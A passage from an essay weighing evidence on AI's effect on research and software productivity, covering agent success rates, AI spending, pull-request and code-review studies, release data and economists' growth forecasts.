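| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| All tasks, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| All tasks, October, with effortless checking | 46% | 1.6 hours | 1.9 |
| Monitoring training | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

In this example, effortless checking would help a lot, but an agent that succeeded as often on every task as it does on monitoring would help more. Getting researchers to use agents more would help less than either change. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so agents' success rate on the rest of their work is probably lower.

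The spending figures also cast doubt on Anthropic's assumption about costs. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports a maximum of $23,000. At $6 for each hour of human work replaced, $2,400 would replace 400 hours of work a day, as much as 50 people do in eight hours. It's hard to believe the median researcher gets that much useful work from agents. More likely, much of the money goes on failed attempts and work nobody would have paid a person to do.

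Anthropic's staff rely on AI to a similar degree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, since an agent can easily write more of them than a task needs.

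There is some evidence that the research itself is also moving faster. According to 新智元, METR estimated that Claude was improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and credited Claude with about 80% of the increase. 新智元 also quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that code is no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and computing power still are.

This gives the adoption view some support, because very heavy use of AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace in this field. But the researcher's comment doesn't fit either view well. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, with or without AI, and good ideas are scarce partly because agents are still weak at producing them.

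### What happened to programmers

Software firms have also adopted AI widely, and they keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The average number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

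New hires can't explain the increase, because the 246 developers active in both periods raised their output by a similar factor, 2.15. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't go up. This is one of the best results for the adoption view, since a company pushed its staff to use AI and got about twice as much work without an obvious fall in quality.

It is less clear how much of the rise was real progress, or how much AI contributed to it. One of the study's statistical models links adopting AI with about 27% more pull requests, well short of a doubling. Developers who had to double their pull requests could also have split their work into smaller changes. And a low reversal rate shows only that people rarely noticed a problem serious enough to undo a change.

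Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. It was still only about $19, but that figure excludes another AI tool and the time people spent on engineering and review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes what is apparently the same mid-sized company, where an order to double output also doubled the code to review, and AI review largely replaced human review. This fits the verification view's claim that more output creates more checking. It also suggests that a firm can get past the limit if it is willing to trust AI reviewers.

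*Level Up!* describes a debate between those who see human review as the bottleneck and those who believe people must stay involved and accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company that takes the first view, forbids people to review the code its agents write.

Older data suggest that AI use can lengthen reviews when people still do the reviewing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the software company Faros AI, which covered more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their review time was 91% longer, their average pull request was 154% larger, and they had 9% more bugs. The study compared different teams, so AI may not have caused all of the differences.

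MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Their result counts against the full adoption view, since most of the additional coding didn't lead to additional products. It's weaker evidence for the verification view. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. The other 64% could include testing and review, but also design, deciding what to build and talking to customers. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is another limit.

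The findings of He et al. and Demirer and colleagues are compatible, because pull requests come early in software development and releases come late. Anthropic's trial with social scientists found the same pattern, with an increase in new projects but not in papers.

### Optimists and sceptics

The economist Smith (2026) recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* that a few years ago many researchers thought science was slowing because people had already found the easy ideas. He is optimistic because AI can do things that human researchers can't, even in groups. If he is right, the calculations in this section underestimate the speedup, because they include only the gains from AI doing existing work faster.

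Scientists who use AI are mostly optimistic too. Liao and colleagues found that 98% of those they surveyed expect it to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it lets them finish research tasks faster. In Anthropic's survey, 38% said AI already matches the best researchers at data analysis, and 94% expect it to do so by 2030. About 40% expect AI to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 64% by 2035, while 16% think it never will. But both groups already used AI, and people who know one stage of research well may misjudge how fast the whole process can go.

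Some optimists expect AI to progress in science as it has in coding. R&D World reports that Anthropic launched Claude Science with an image comparing AI's progress in science with its earlier progress in coding. The comparison is reasonable for data analysis, where a model can practise on problems with known answers, but much weaker for drug development. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, criticised drug companies for lacking the chip industry's urgency, and the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe objected to comparing the two industries. Chip designers can improve a product they fully specified themselves, whereas drug developers work with bodies that nobody designed and that biologists only partly understand.

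Economists disagree just as widely about growth in the whole economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years with a thought experiment by Chad Jones, in which AI takes over innovation and growth reaches perhaps 10% a year. At that rate, the economy would be about 2.6 times as large after ten years. Jones does not present the scenario as a prediction.

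Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit economic growth within the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Imas is sceptical even though he co-led the Google study that found large time savings for scientists. To become ten times richer in 15 years, the world would have to grow by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be 100 times richer after 30. Moll argues that several things would all have to go right for this to happen, including automation spreading far faster than it ever has and people continuing to want whatever AI makes cheap.

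Their argument is about GDP, but both conditions have counterparts in science. Scientists seem to meet the first fairly well, since they have adopted AI quickly. The second is harder to meet, because if statisticians produced sixteen times as many results, other scientists couldn't read or apply most of them, and the benefit would be much less than sixteenfold.

Codreanu gave Gamble a simpler reason for caution, which is that discovery is still constrained by the kinds of tasks AI may not yet be very good at. Better AI models could remove some of those constraints within a few years. But even if AI could run whole projects by 2030, as 40% of Anthropic's respondents expect, under the company's own model chemists would produce only three or four times as much as before unless robots also took over much of the physical work.
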